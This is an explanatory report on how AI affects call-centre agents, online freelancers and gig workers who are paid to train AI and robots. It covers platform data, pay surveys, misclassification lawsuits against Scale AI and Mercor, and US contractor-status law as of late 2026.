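Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is one of a few companies that have replaced agents with AI and then changed course. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. This did not necessarily mean 700 lost jobs, because most of its human agents worked for outsourcing companies, which could move them to other clients. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service, and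 that Klarna was recruiting people again. It was testing a small scheme, which Siemiatkowski compared to Uber, in which people such as students could log in from home and work when it suited them. These hours resemble gig work, but they don't determine whether the recruits are legally employees or contractors.

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing a voice bot. The union objected that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime to cope. In August the bank apologised and let the staff keep their jobs, so they remained on its payroll throughout.

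Two cases can't show which outcome is more common, but a company with a small support team has a reason to prefer Klarna's arrangement. Under the staffing rule described earlier, a manager who needs 36 busy agents on average schedules 48 (36 plus twice the square root of 36), who are busy 75% of the time. If a chatbot takes three-quarters of the chats, she needs only nine busy agents on average and schedules 15, who are busy 60% of the time. Using the introduction's figures, an employee's cost per busy hour rises from $33 to nearly $42, while a contractor's stays at $30.

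This applies much less to large centres. With 3,600 agents busy on average, the same chatbot would reduce utilisation only from 97% to 94%, a level at which employees are still cheaper. A small company can get the same advantage by hiring a vendor that pools calls from many clients, so automation may lead small teams to use vendors as easily as gig workers. Agents also tend to need more training and access to customers' accounts to handle the calls that chatbots can't resolve, which favours supervised workers.

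### Why online profiles may miss gig work

Online profiles are a poor place to look for former call-centre agents who now drive or deliver food. People keep these profiles to impress employers, so someone delivering meals while looking for an office job has little reason to list the delivery work. She may leave the call centre as her current job and be counted as still employed there, or give that job an end date and list nothing after it.

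In the United States, 1.3% of Indeed profiles list a gig platform, while about 3.5% of workers did platform work according to 2023 tax records. People with Indeed profiles aren't typical of all workers, but the gap suggests that profiles miss more than half of platform work.

Profile data could understate the share of former agents who move into gig work. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 agents lose their jobs. Of these, 500 find other payroll jobs and update their profiles, 300 start driving for apps and 200 find no work. If only 30 of the drivers add the new work to their profiles, the data show 530 people with new jobs, 6% of them in gig work. The true share among those working is 300 out of 800, or 38%.

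The bias could be smaller, because some people with new office jobs don't update their profiles either. It could be larger in the Philippines or India, where informal work is common and many people have no profile at all. Tax and benefit records like the Dutch ones would avoid most of this problem, at least where gig workers file returns. Researchers would need to link the records to a list of call centres that had brought in chatbots, and follow applicants as well as staff.

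## Online freelancers after ChatGPT

A company that buys writing or design from online freelancers can stop buying from one week to the next, while a call centre can shrink slowly as its agents quit. On Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.com, clients hire self-employed people, often in another country, to translate, write code, draw logos or edit videos from home. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) cites an estimate that 8.5 million people had found work through such sites by 2020, 2.3 million of them full-time.

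### Hiring one job at a time

On Upwork, clients post jobs and freelancers send in proposals. Clients can also search freelancers' profiles, which show skills, past jobs, client ratings and an hourly rate, and invite people to apply. On Fiverr, freelancers advertise services at set prices and clients order them. Many people use these sites only now and then. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, found that the average Upwork freelancer started a job every two or three months and earned around $200 a month.

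Each freelance job is a separate purchase, so a client can give the next one to a machine without laying anyone off. Suppose two shops need product descriptions. The first has a marketing assistant who spends one day a week writing them. When a chatbot takes over, she has that day for other work and still has a job. The second shop buys its descriptions on Upwork. When it switches to a chatbot, it stops posting the job, and the freelancer loses all the income from it.

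Ramp (2026), which sells corporate payment cards and expense software, argues that AI will affect freelancers first because clients can let a contract lapse without paying severance. Freelance tasks such as fixing code or designing a logo also have clear limits and don't require much knowledge of the company. An employee's job mixes tasks that AI can do with meetings, emails and supervision, so automation takes longer to show up in payroll figures, as Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* points out.

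### The first months after ChatGPT

Hui and colleagues studied about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared freelancers who offer writing, editing and proofreading with those in less affected work, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They also compared designers and artists with other freelancers before and after two image generators, DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, came out earlier that year.

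Demirci and colleagues counted 1.4 million job posts published on a large, unnamed freelancing site between July 2021 and July 2023. Their comparison group was data entry, audio and video work, which they expected AI to affect least.

| Type of work | Job posts (Demirci and colleagues) | Jobs per freelancer (Hui and colleagues) | Earnings per freelancer (Hui and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | −30% | −2.0% | −5.2% |
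| Software, apps and websites | −21% | – | – |
| Engineering | −10% | – | – |
| Graphic design | −18% | – | – |
| 3D modelling | −16% | – | – |
| Design, images and art together | – | −2.1% | −5.2% |

For writing, the fall in job posts is 15 times the fall in jobs per freelancer. This is more likely because many of the missing posts would never have led to a hire than because freelancers left. As few as a quarter of the posts in Demirci and colleagues' data led to a hire, and clients who were only half-interested in hiring may have been especially likely to try ChatGPT instead. For departures to explain the gap, many freelancers would have had to leave within five months. For example, if 1,000 posts led to 250 hires, one for each of 250 writers, and posts and hires both fell by 30%, there would be 175 hires. For each remaining writer to have only 2% less work, 71 of the 250 would have had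 to leave. The job-post figures therefore probably overstate the work that freelancers lost.

The earnings figures suggest that pay per job fell too. A writer with 2% fewer jobs and 5.2% lower earnings makes about 3% less per job, because she either accepted lower prices or took smaller jobs. On average earnings of $200 a month, the total loss is only about $10 a month.

Experienced freelancers did no better than the rest, and Hui and colleagues found suggestive evidence that people with higher ratings, more past work and higher rates lost more. Brookings suggests this is because a beginner with a chatbot can now produce something close to an expert's work, so clients see less reason to pay extra for the expert.

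### Reputation counts for less and price for more

More recent evidence supports that explanation. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from the start of 2021 to March 2026. They scored each line of work by the share of its tasks that a chatbot could help someone finish at least twice as fast without lowering the quality. Photography scored 2%, accounting 20% and legal translation 80%.

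After ChatGPT's release, translators, the freelancers whose work was most exposed, lost 7.0% of their contracts relative to freelancers in unexposed work. In the last four quarters the gap was 9.6%. The average freelancer's exposure was about a third of a translator's, which implies a loss of roughly 3% over those four quarters.

Siddiq and Zhang also studied how clients choose freelancers. They used a statistical model to predict how many contracts each freelancer gets from her profile and hourly rate, then measured how much each factor contributed to the prediction. In the most exposed work, the combined contribution of freelancers' self-descriptions, credentials and reputations fell by 7.8%, while that of price rose by 1.1%.

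Over the last four quarters, demand for the more expensive half of freelancers fell by about 8% relative to the cheaper half, beyond any such shift in unexposed work. Over the whole period since ChatGPT, the relative fall was about 3%, which could be due to chance. If price mattered more because clients had started to treat a high rate as a sign of quality, expensive freelancers should have gained work instead.

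These results suggest that online freelancing is becoming more like driving for Uber, where customers don't mind who does the work. If chatbots narrow the gap between strong and weak freelancers, clients have less reason to choose one over another, and freelancers have to compete on price. Even those who spent years learning a trade would then become commodity-skill workers.

The study covers only accounts that were still visible in March 2026, so it leaves out freelancers who gave up and closed theirs, and they probably lost the most. It also measures only the gap between exposed and unexposed work. If a client stops using Upwork altogether, translators and photographers both lose work, and the comparison misses that shared loss.

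### Fewer clients on Upwork and Fiverr

Upwork had 763,000 active clients in the second quarter of 2026, 4% fewer than a year before, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*. The value of the work sold through the site fell 3.6% to $966 million. In the third quarter it was $914 million, according to Upwork (2026), which described a continuing shift towards complex work and larger clients.

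Upwork had earlier identified about 10% of its volume as more exposed to automation, and it told investors that this part was shrinking faster than expected. If the rest had held steady, the exposed part would have had to shrink by 36% in a year to produce a 3.6% fall overall.

Fiverr, whose customers buy much smaller jobs, is losing business faster. In the second quarter, its active buyers fell by 21.9% to 2.7 million and its marketplace revenue fell by 15.5%, according to Calcalist, an Israeli financial newspaper. An investor commentary on Webull, a share-trading site, says that transactions for projects under $1,000 fell by more than 10% and writing and translation by more than 24%.

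Both companies emphasise that the remaining clients spend more. At Fiverr, spending per buyer rose 15.6% to $368 a year. This average can rise even if no client spends more, because it goes up when low-spending buyers leave. Total spending is a better guide to freelancers' incomes, and it fell by about 10% over the year because Fiverr had 21.9% fewer buyers.

### Three cents of AI for a dollar of freelance work

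Platform figures don't show whether the missing clients bought AI instead, but Ramp, which processes firms' card payments and bills, can see what the same firm spends on both. Using Ramp's data, Stevens (2026) found in *Payrolls to Prompts* that Upwork, Fiverr and five similar sites received 0.66% of firms' spending at the end of 2021 and 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that bought freelance work in the second quarter of 2022 bought none three years later.

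Some of those firms would have stopped anyway, because a company that hires a designer for a new website doesn't need another one every year. Stevens therefore compared firms that had relied heavily on freelance sites with firms that had used them little. The heavy users cut freelance spending more and increased AI spending earlier and by more. For each dollar they cut, they spent about three cents more on AI, compared with 30 cents in the next group. One weakness is that the heavy users' freelance spending had already dropped between late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, although the later fall was much larger and lasted.

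The three-cent figure also excludes staff time. Someone at the firm, usually an employee, now has to write the prompt, read the result and correct it. So when AI replaces a freelancer, the little human work that remains often moves from a contractor to an employee.

Replaced freelance work can explain only a small part of firms' AI spending. Freelance sites' share of firms' spending fell by 0.52 percentage points. If firms spend three cents on AI for each dollar of freelance work they replace, that decline would account for about 0.016 points of AI spending, or roughly half a percent of AI's 2.85% share. Even at 30 cents, it would account for only about 5%. Firms spend nearly all of their AI money on other things, possibly including work that employees used to do.

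### How many freelance projects AI can finish

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to test AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which reviewers judge its work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

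A higher score matters to a client because a failed AI attempt costs money. Suppose a freelancer charges $300 for a project, an AI attempt costs $20, and the client spends $50 worth of time checking the result. If the attempt fails, the client hires the freelancer anyway, and the total cost rises from $300 to $370.

| AI's success rate | Average cost of trying AI first | Cost of hiring the freelancer at once |
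|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $363 | $300 |
| 21% | $307 | $300 |
| 41.3% | $246 | $300 |

Trying AI first saves money on average once its success rate passes 23%, the $70 cost of an attempt divided by the freelancer's $300 fee. On these figures, clients had no reason to try AI on a typical project in 2025, but they have good reason to now. Freelancers could therefore lose work quite suddenly when a model passes the break-even point, even if AI improves gradually.

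The cost of checking matters as much as the score. If checking the work takes the client a few minutes and costs $10, the break-even rate falls to 10%. A client can judge a logo quickly but not a legal translation, at least if they can't read the language. This may be one reason small, simple jobs have left the platforms first.

The effect of the latest models on freelancers is not yet visible. Siddiq and Zhang's data end in March 2026, and the platforms' results run only to September.

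### Could AI move payroll work to contractors?

Some economists expect AI to increase the use of outside workers. *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), by Peyman Shahidi and colleagues, argues that AI agents that search, negotiate and buy on people's behalf could greatly reduce the cost of using markets. If AI can find a freelancer, write the brief and check the result, Coase's reasoning implies that firms should buy more work from outside and employ fewer people. The anthropologist Mary Gray, who co-wrote *Ghost Work* (2019), has also warned that automation may break full-time jobs into pieces of contract work.

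Suppose a monthly report costs a firm $500 to produce in-house. A freelancer charges $400, but finding her, briefing her and checking her work costs another $200, so the firm has an employee do it. If AI cuts that extra cost to $60, the freelancer's total falls to $460 and the firm hires her instead.

But a firm also has to brief and check a machine, and those costs fall too. If AI can write the report for $20, and briefing and checking cost the same $60, the total is $80 and neither the employee nor the freelancer gets the work. The argument therefore holds only for tasks that AI can specify and check but can't do, such as photographing a product. As AI improves, there will probably be fewer such tasks.

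Stevens found that firms that adopt AI spend less on freelance sites. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked Ramp's spending data to employment records for 21,559 American firms and found that headcount grew at the heaviest AI spenders. Over the two years after they adopted AI, these firms had 10.2% more staff and 12% more entry-level staff than similar firms that had not yet adopted it. Firms that spent little on AI saw no clear change. If firms were moving payroll work to freelancers, those that adopt AI should spend more on freelance sites and employ fewer people.

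Fast-growing firms buy more AI, so AI may not have caused all of this growth. The headcounts also come from online profiles. A contractor who works mainly for one firm and lists it as her employer would look like staff, so the headcounts could hide a shift between employment and contract work. Stevens's figures have a similar gap because they cover only seven freelance sites. A firm that replaces two employees with one contractor it already knows and pays directly would look as if it had only cut jobs.

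AI may also have made it harder to choose a freelancer. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where clients used to learn something useful about applicants from carefully written applications. Chatbots let anyone write one with little effort, so clients now learn much less from them. Siddiq and Zhang cite research which found that job posts also become more generic and less informative when clients draft them with AI.

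Upwork is betting that AI will help clients find people. In November it put its marketplace inside popular AI tools so that chatbot users can hire people there, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Embeds Freelance Marketplace Inside Top AI Tools* (2026). The company is also expanding into employment through Lifted, its business for large clients, which offers an "employer of record" service, in which an outside company legally employs a worker on a client's behalf. Upwork reports strong demand for this service in the United States and Canada and is buying WorkMotion, which provides it in other countries. If AI makes outside workers easier to use, some of them will be employees of these outside companies rather than contractors.

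### Do contractors lose work before employees?

The evidence better fits the opposite argument, that AI replaces contractors first. Freelancers' jobs and earnings fell within months of ChatGPT's release. But some employees were also affected. Kharazian and colleagues summarise a study of payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for many employers. It found that after ChatGPT's release, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI. Stevens adds that employment of more experienced workers in those occupations was broadly stable.

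That 16% is larger than the 7 to 10% that Upwork freelancers lost in the most exposed work, but the first figure is for jobs and the second is for contracts, and they cover people at different career stages. Everyone in Siddiq and Zhang's sample already had work on Upwork in 2022, so the study leaves out people who tried to start freelancing later. Newcomers may well have done worse than the 7 to 10% suggests, since they have few ratings and face more competition for each job. How established workers are may matter as much as whether they are freelancers or employees.

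The ADP payroll study and the Ramp figures on entry-level staff can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The Ramp study follows firms that spend heavily on AI, and their growth is concentrated in the information sector. The ADP study follows occupations exposed to AI across all kinds of employers, including those that hire fewer young people without growing elsewhere.

### Where the freelancers went

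Some freelancers moved into other kinds of work on the same sites. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found that demand fell in the markets where ChatGPT could do the work. According to Stevens's summary, the study also found that the chatbot helped freelancers move into programming. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites research in which demand rose for skilled freelancers in work that complements AI, such as machine-learning programming, but fell for novices in the same fields. A translator who switches to programming starts as a novice and so may face falling demand there too.

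Studies disagree about whether programmers also lost freelance work. Demirci and colleagues found that posts for software and web development had fallen 21% by mid-2023, but *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research in which translators lost work while technical freelancers benefited. The results may differ because the studies cover different sites and sort jobs differently.

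Many freelancers stayed and used AI themselves. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, of whom 21 used AI in their work and 16 said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for freelancers. Thirteen were in both groups. One designer said a logo used to take three to five days and AI could now make one in at most 15 minutes. Designers can profit from that speed only until clients learn that they can make logos with AI themselves. Thirty interviews can't show how common these experiences are, but they explain why a freelancer might depend on a tool she expects to lose work to.

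Relying on AI may also make it harder for freelancers to recover. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that as they move from making things to checking what AI has made, they lose the skills that would let them charge more. Falling pay then leaves them less time to learn new skills.

There is less evidence on whether freelancers cut their prices. Siddiq and Zhang found that posted hourly rates were fairly stable, but 61% of the contracts in their data had a fixed price, and freelancers can bid lower on those without changing their posted rates. Work also moved to freelancers with lower rates, which would reduce average pay even if nobody cut their prices.

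*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* cites a study which found that freelancers bid on fewer jobs and that some left the platform altogether. Nobody has followed those who left to see whether they found a payroll job, moved to another app, took up paid work training AI models or stopped working. Hui and colleagues cite earlier evidence that few freelancers use several sites at once and that online and offline hiring are poor substitutes for each other. If so, most people who lost work on Upwork would lose income rather than simply move to another site.

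Researchers could answer part of the question with American tax records by linking freelancers' platform income to their later wages, as Abraham and colleagues did for taxi and Uber drivers. Freelancers in countries like Bangladesh would be much harder to follow, because their clients and the platform are usually abroad and no single tax authority has records of both their online income and their later earnings.

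## Gig workers paid to train AI and robots

People who lose work to AI, including freelancers on sites like Upwork, can sometimes earn money by helping to train it. Language models learn mostly from existing text, but developers also pay people to write example answers, choose the better of two replies, or try to provoke harmful ones. Others record speech in a particular accent, film themselves doing housework for companies that build robots, or label photographs so that software learns to recognise cyclists.

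### DoorDash couriers film their chores

DoorDash launched a service called Tasks on 19 March 2026. Couriers can use their normal app for short errands, such as photographing a restaurant's dishes or closing a Waymo's door. A separate app offers work unrelated to deliveries, such as loading a dishwasher, folding clothes or recording an unscripted conversation in Spanish, according to Bloomberg Law's *DoorDash’s New Paid Gigs Turn Couriers Into AI, Robot Trainers* (2026). For one assignment, a courier wears a body camera, washes at least five dishes and holds each one up to the lens for a few seconds. This pays a few dollars, according to The Next Web's *DoorDash launches Tasks* (2026).

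DoorDash uses the recordings to evaluate its own AI models and those of partners in retail, insurance, hospitality and technology, according to Claims Journal's *DoorDash’s New Paid Tasks Turn Couriers into AI and Robot Trainers* (2026). Couriers see the pay before they accept a task, but DoorDash has not published average rates or a minimum. The Next Web notes that the company has not explained what rights couriers have over footage of their own homes. At launch the service excluded California, Colorado, New York City and Seattle, which have stricter rules on gig work and privacy than most of the country.

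A rival, the shift-work app Instawork, pays people in Los Angeles about $80 for two hours of footage, according to The Hustle's *Why do your chores for free when you could be paid*. They wear a phone on a headset and wristbands that record their movements. Each clip must last between 2 and 15 minutes, so two hours of footage takes at least eight clips. If setting up and repeating failed clips doubled the time, the pay would be $20 an hour. That is still more than the $12 an hour the driver in the earlier examples has left after paying for her car, but few homes have enough washing-up to film for hours every day.

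DoorDash (2026) reports that couriers completed more than 2 million tasks between 2024 and the launch. The company has more than 8 million couriers in the United States, which works out to about one task for every four couriers. Nearly all of those tasks came before the new app, so the total is a poor measure of how many people film chores.

DoorDash also pays couriers to load its delivery robot, Dot, which can drive to a customer's home but can't collect food from a restaurant counter. In July a courier near Phoenix received about $5 to go to a restaurant two miles away, put an order in the robot and photograph it, according to 凤凰网科技's *美外卖平台DoorDash让骑手给配送机器人“装货”，5分钟支付5美元* (2026). The job took about five minutes. If the drive there took another six, the pay was about $27 an hour before car costs and waiting time.

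The courier had expected the restaurant's staff to load the robot. Robert Bruno, a professor of labour relations at the University of Illinois, said using couriers for this might eventually lower labour costs at busy restaurants. If so, a few minutes of work would move from restaurant employees to gig workers. DoorDash calls the scheme a small pilot for busy periods and says couriers will still make the vast majority of deliveries.

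### Uber's tasks for drivers

Uber announced a similar scheme, called digital tasks, in October 2025. Drivers in an American pilot could record speech, photograph particular things or upload documents in different languages, according to Fortune (2025). Uploading a Spanish-language menu paid up to $1. At that rate, a driver would need to upload 12 menus every hour to match the $12 an hour she keeps from driving. Uber has not disclosed other rates or how many drivers are eligible, and the supply of tasks depends on what its clients need.

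The tasks come from Uber AI Solutions, a division that sells training data. Uber says the tasks are unrelated to its own robotaxi partnerships, but Axios' *Uber wants drivers to train AI in their free time* (2025) notes that the division's clients include Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, and Tier IV, which develops self-driving technology. Some drivers may therefore be helping to automate driving.

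Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive, said that drivers had asked for more ways to earn during "downtime". However, Capital Brief reports that Uber won't allow drivers to do digital tasks while driving or waiting for a ride. If Uber enforces that rule strictly, drivers can do the tasks only when they would otherwise be off work. If they could do them while waiting, the tasks could make up for some of that unpaid time. A driver who is busy 60% of the time has 24 idle minutes an hour, and filling them with tasks paying $12 an hour would earn her another $4.80.

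The sociologist Antonio Casilli argues in *AI, Uber, and the Great Digital Labor Convergence* that Uber has long collected useful data from drivers without paying for it, and now pays for some of it to keep them on the platform. He doubts that this data work will raise their incomes much. His research group, DiPLab, has found people earning as little as $6 a month from labelling data, though that figure also depends on how many hours they worked.

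### What AI trainers earn

Mercor, Surge AI and Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, recruit people for harder work, such as writing and checking answers in law, science or programming. Fewer people can do this, so it pays more. A lawsuit alleges that Outlier advertised $25 to $40 an hour and then reduced or refused some payments (New England Biz Law Update, *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification*, 2025).

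*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* has some of the best evidence on what American data workers earn. It was published by AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company and its suppliers, and TechEquity, a campaign group. They surveyed 160 people between April and July 2025 and found a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. The last column below subtracts the worker's share of payroll tax.

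| Contract | Share of respondents | Median hourly pay | After payroll tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time employee | 36% | $21.00 | $19.39 |
| Independent contractor | 19% | $20.50 | $17.61 |
| Part-time employee | 45% | $14.60 | $13.48 |

Four-fifths of the respondents were employees, mostly of vendors such as Telus and GlobalLogic that supply labour to Google and other technology companies. AI training is therefore often done by employees, though much of it is part-time and only 23% of respondents had health insurance through their employer. Contractors earned slightly less than full-time employees before tax, so their pay did not compensate for their higher taxes and weaker protection.

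The survey is small, and its organisers found respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Pay also varies widely outside the survey. UCLA Anderson Review reports that legislators have cited an estimated median of $1.77 an hour on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for very small online tasks.

### Unpaid hours and short projects

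Two-thirds of the survey's respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid when no tasks were available. A contractor with 29 paid hours a week at $20.50 an hour would earn $594.50 a week.

| Unpaid waiting per week | Pay per hour, including waiting | After payroll tax |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20.50 | $17.61 |
| 3 hours | $18.58 | $15.96 |
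| 8 hours | $16.07 | $13.80 |

Even with eight hours of waiting, she keeps more per hour than the driver in the earlier example, who has $10.30 an hour left after car costs and payroll tax. She would need to have more than 20 unpaid hours a week before driving paid better. Some contractors may also do other unpaid work. One lawsuit alleges that Scale AI required unpaid hours for training and learning about new projects, according to Clarkson Law Firm, which represents workers.

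The bigger problem is getting 29 paid hours every week. The Pulitzer Center describes a worker called Tasneem, who spends much of her day refreshing her screen, hoping for a project from Mindrift, an AI training platform. For one project, called Elephant, applicants had to post an elephant emoji under the announcement, and those who were slow got nothing. Workers compete for these places because platforms can sign up far more people than they need at no cost and don't pay them to wait.

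There is little systematic evidence on how long projects last. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, the median respondent had been with their employer for a year, and 21% had stayed for more than three years. The short median tenure may reflect short projects, but much of the industry is so new that few people could have worked in it for long.

Many respondents still liked the work because they could do it from home at hours that suited them. A third of them had a disability, and some had health problems or caring duties that ruled out an ordinary workplace. A Scale AI spokesperson defended the company's contracts, telling Gazetteer SF that it offers flexible work and that feedback from contributors is "overwhelmingly positive".

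### Lawsuits over contractor status

Critics argue that the platforms control people too closely to call them independent. In December 2024 Steve McKinney, a former contributor, sued Scale AI in San Francisco. His complaint alleged that the company took periodic screenshots of people's computers, cut their pay when tasks ran over its time estimates, and moved them to lower-paying projects without notice.

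Under California's test, a worker is an employee unless the firm proves that it doesn't control the work, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the worker runs an independent business doing that kind of work. The second condition is particularly hard for Scale AI to meet, since it sells labelled data.

Scale AI denied liability but agreed to a $12.5 million settlement, which has preliminary court approval, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale AI while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. If 25,000 people qualified, they would get an average of $500 each before legal fees. The settlement doesn't decide whether these workers were legally employees, so Scale AI has not had to turn its contractors into employees.

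Federal action has achieved less. The Department of Labor had been investigating Scale AI for possible breaches of federal wage law since at least August 2024, but dropped the case in May 2025 (Babu, 2025, *US Department of Labor closes investigation into Scale AI*).

The largest recent case is against Mercor, which supplies workers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A suit filed in a Texas federal court on 8 May 2026 alleges that the company misclassified more than 30,000 people to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). In June, Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration, a private process outside the courts (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). If workers then had to bring their claims individually, few would find a few hundred dollars worth pursuing.

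In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. It alleges that up to 19 trackers follow people on Scale AI's Outlier platform, recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026). DiPLab found that the records could be turned into a video of the whole work session. Scale AI replied that it discloses these practices and that contributors consent to them, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). The complaints concern data protection, but such evidence could also matter in a case about whether workers are employees or contractors.

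In trucking, closer monitoring moved drivers onto payrolls because it let carriers trust employees with expensive trucks. AI trainers use their own computers, so the platform has no equipment to protect, and it can immediately offer a refused task to someone else. These conditions resemble Uber's more than a trucking company's, which helps explain why AI trainers are contractors even though they are closely monitored.

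### Could it replace the work that drivers and clerks lose?

The tasks open to any driver or courier provide very little work. If DoorDash's 2 million tasks took 15 minutes each, they gave couriers 500,000 hours of work between 2024 and March 2026. Waymo's half a million weekly trips would take human drivers about 250,000 hours, so Waymo does 500,000 hours' worth of driving in about two weeks.

The expert platforms may provide far more work. Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers. If one in ten of them worked three hours a week, that would be 270,000 hours a week, slightly more than the driving Waymo has replaced. But these freelancers are spread around the world, and a driver in Phoenix who speaks only English and left school at 18 has little chance of getting the better-paid projects.

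Clerks are better placed to move into AI training. Someone who has answered customers' emails for years can probably judge whether a chatbot's reply is clear, and Telus runs both call centres and AI-training projects. But clerks would most likely find part-time work at around $14.60 an hour, and nobody has measured how many make this move.

### Training data lasts longer than the job

A robot company that has bought enough footage of dishwashing can keep using it, whereas passengers keep needing new rides. Suppose the company buys 100,000 hours of footage at $40 an hour. That costs $4 million and provides 50 people with full-time work for one year. If the robots then replace 1,000 kitchen workers, those jobs are lost in every following year.

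In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey of data workers, 52% thought they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% thought they were training it to replace their own. These expectations don't prove that AI will replace those jobs, but a developer has no reason to pay for labels that its own model can already produce just as well.

The work continues as long as developers want models to learn new things. UCLA Anderson Review reports a common view that AI will still need a lot of human input, partly because researchers worry that models trained on other models' output will become generic and biased. But as models improve, useful corrections increasingly come from people with expertise the model lacks, which favours Mercor's lawyers and scientists over people who photograph menus.

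Physical tasks may remain available longer to people without specialist skills. DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, expects AI agents to increase demand for delivery networks and human labour (Constantin, 2026, *DoorDash’s Tony Xu says AI agents will increase demand for human labour*). If agents order more meals on people's behalf, couriers could get more work, but only for the deliveries that robots like Dot don't make.

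## Labour law and limits on robotaxis

DoorDash kept its app for filming chores out of several places with strict rules on gig work or privacy. Laws like these affect both which contracts firms offer and when they replace people with machines. A law that raises drivers' pay also makes robotaxis cheaper by comparison.

Suppose a driver costs a platform $24 an hour. A robotaxi doing the same work costs $30 an hour today, and that cost falls by $2 a year, so the platform switches to robotaxis after three years. If a new law raises the driver's pay to $28, the platform switches after one year. The table shows how much more a driver earns before the switch than she would in her next best job, which pays $21 an hour, if she works 1,500 hours a year.

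| Robotaxi's hourly cost today | Driver's hourly pay | Years until the switch | Driver's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $24 | 3 | $13,500 |
| $30 | $28 (new law) | 1 | $10,500 |
| $40 | $24 | 8 | $36,000 |
| $40 | $28 (new law) | 6 | $63,000 |

On these figures, the law helps her if a robotaxi costs more than $31 an hour today, and hurts her if it costs less and is already close to competitive. The example assumes that the law raises her hourly pay and that robotaxis can take over as soon as they are cheaper, though neither is certain.

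### Contractor or employee: the rules in December 2026

California's AB 5, which took effect in 2020, wrote into law the three-part test at issue in the Scale AI lawsuit. Uber would find it hard to meet the second condition, that the work is outside its usual business. But in November 2020 voters passed Proposition 22, which Uber, Lyft and DoorDash paid to promote. It makes app-based drivers and couriers independent contractors, while AB 5 still covers most other workers.

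In return, Proposition 22 guarantees drivers 120% of the local minimum wage, but only for time spent on trips. If the minimum wage is $17, the guarantee is $20.40 per hour on trips. A driver who spends 60% of her logged-on time on trips is guaranteed only $12.24 per hour logged on, plus a payment per mile towards her car. *Regulating Ride-Sourcing Markets* (Ghasemi, de Ruijter and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that drivers' net income stayed well below the state's minimum wage after the measure passed.

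In 2025 California let ride-hailing drivers bargain collectively while remaining contractors. Uber and Lyft dropped their opposition to the bargaining bill, AB 1340, as part of a deal that also included SB 371, which cut insurance requirements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Uber, Lyft Drop Opposition to California Driver Union Bill* (2025). The state supervises the bargaining because self-employed people who agree on prices among themselves can otherwise break antitrust law.

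A union has to represent all of California's ride-hailing drivers, about 800,000 people. To qualify, it needs the support of 30% of active drivers, whom the law defines as the half who made the most trips in the past six months, excluding anyone with fewer than 20 trips. If half of all drivers count as active, the union needs about 120,000 supporters. Bloomberg Government notes that organisers will have to find these drivers in their cars across the state.

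Federal law uses its own test to decide who gets the federal minimum wage and overtime. The Department of Labor issued a new rule on 19 November 2026, according to Littler's *DOL Releases Final Rule Regarding Independent Contractor Status* (2026). It replaces a 2024 rule that weighed all the circumstances together. The new rule emphasises two factors, the firm's control over the work and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss, according to WisBusiness' *New federal rule reduces ambiguity for worker classification* (2026).

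Both sides could use these factors in a case about Uber. A driver can log off whenever she likes, which suggests she is a contractor, but the app sets the fare and she can do little to earn more except drive longer. In the February proposal that led to the rule, the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) also advised giving more weight to what happens in practice than to what a contract allows. That would help a driver whose contract lets her refuse trips but whose app penalises her for refusing, and a firm that reserves the right to give orders but never does.

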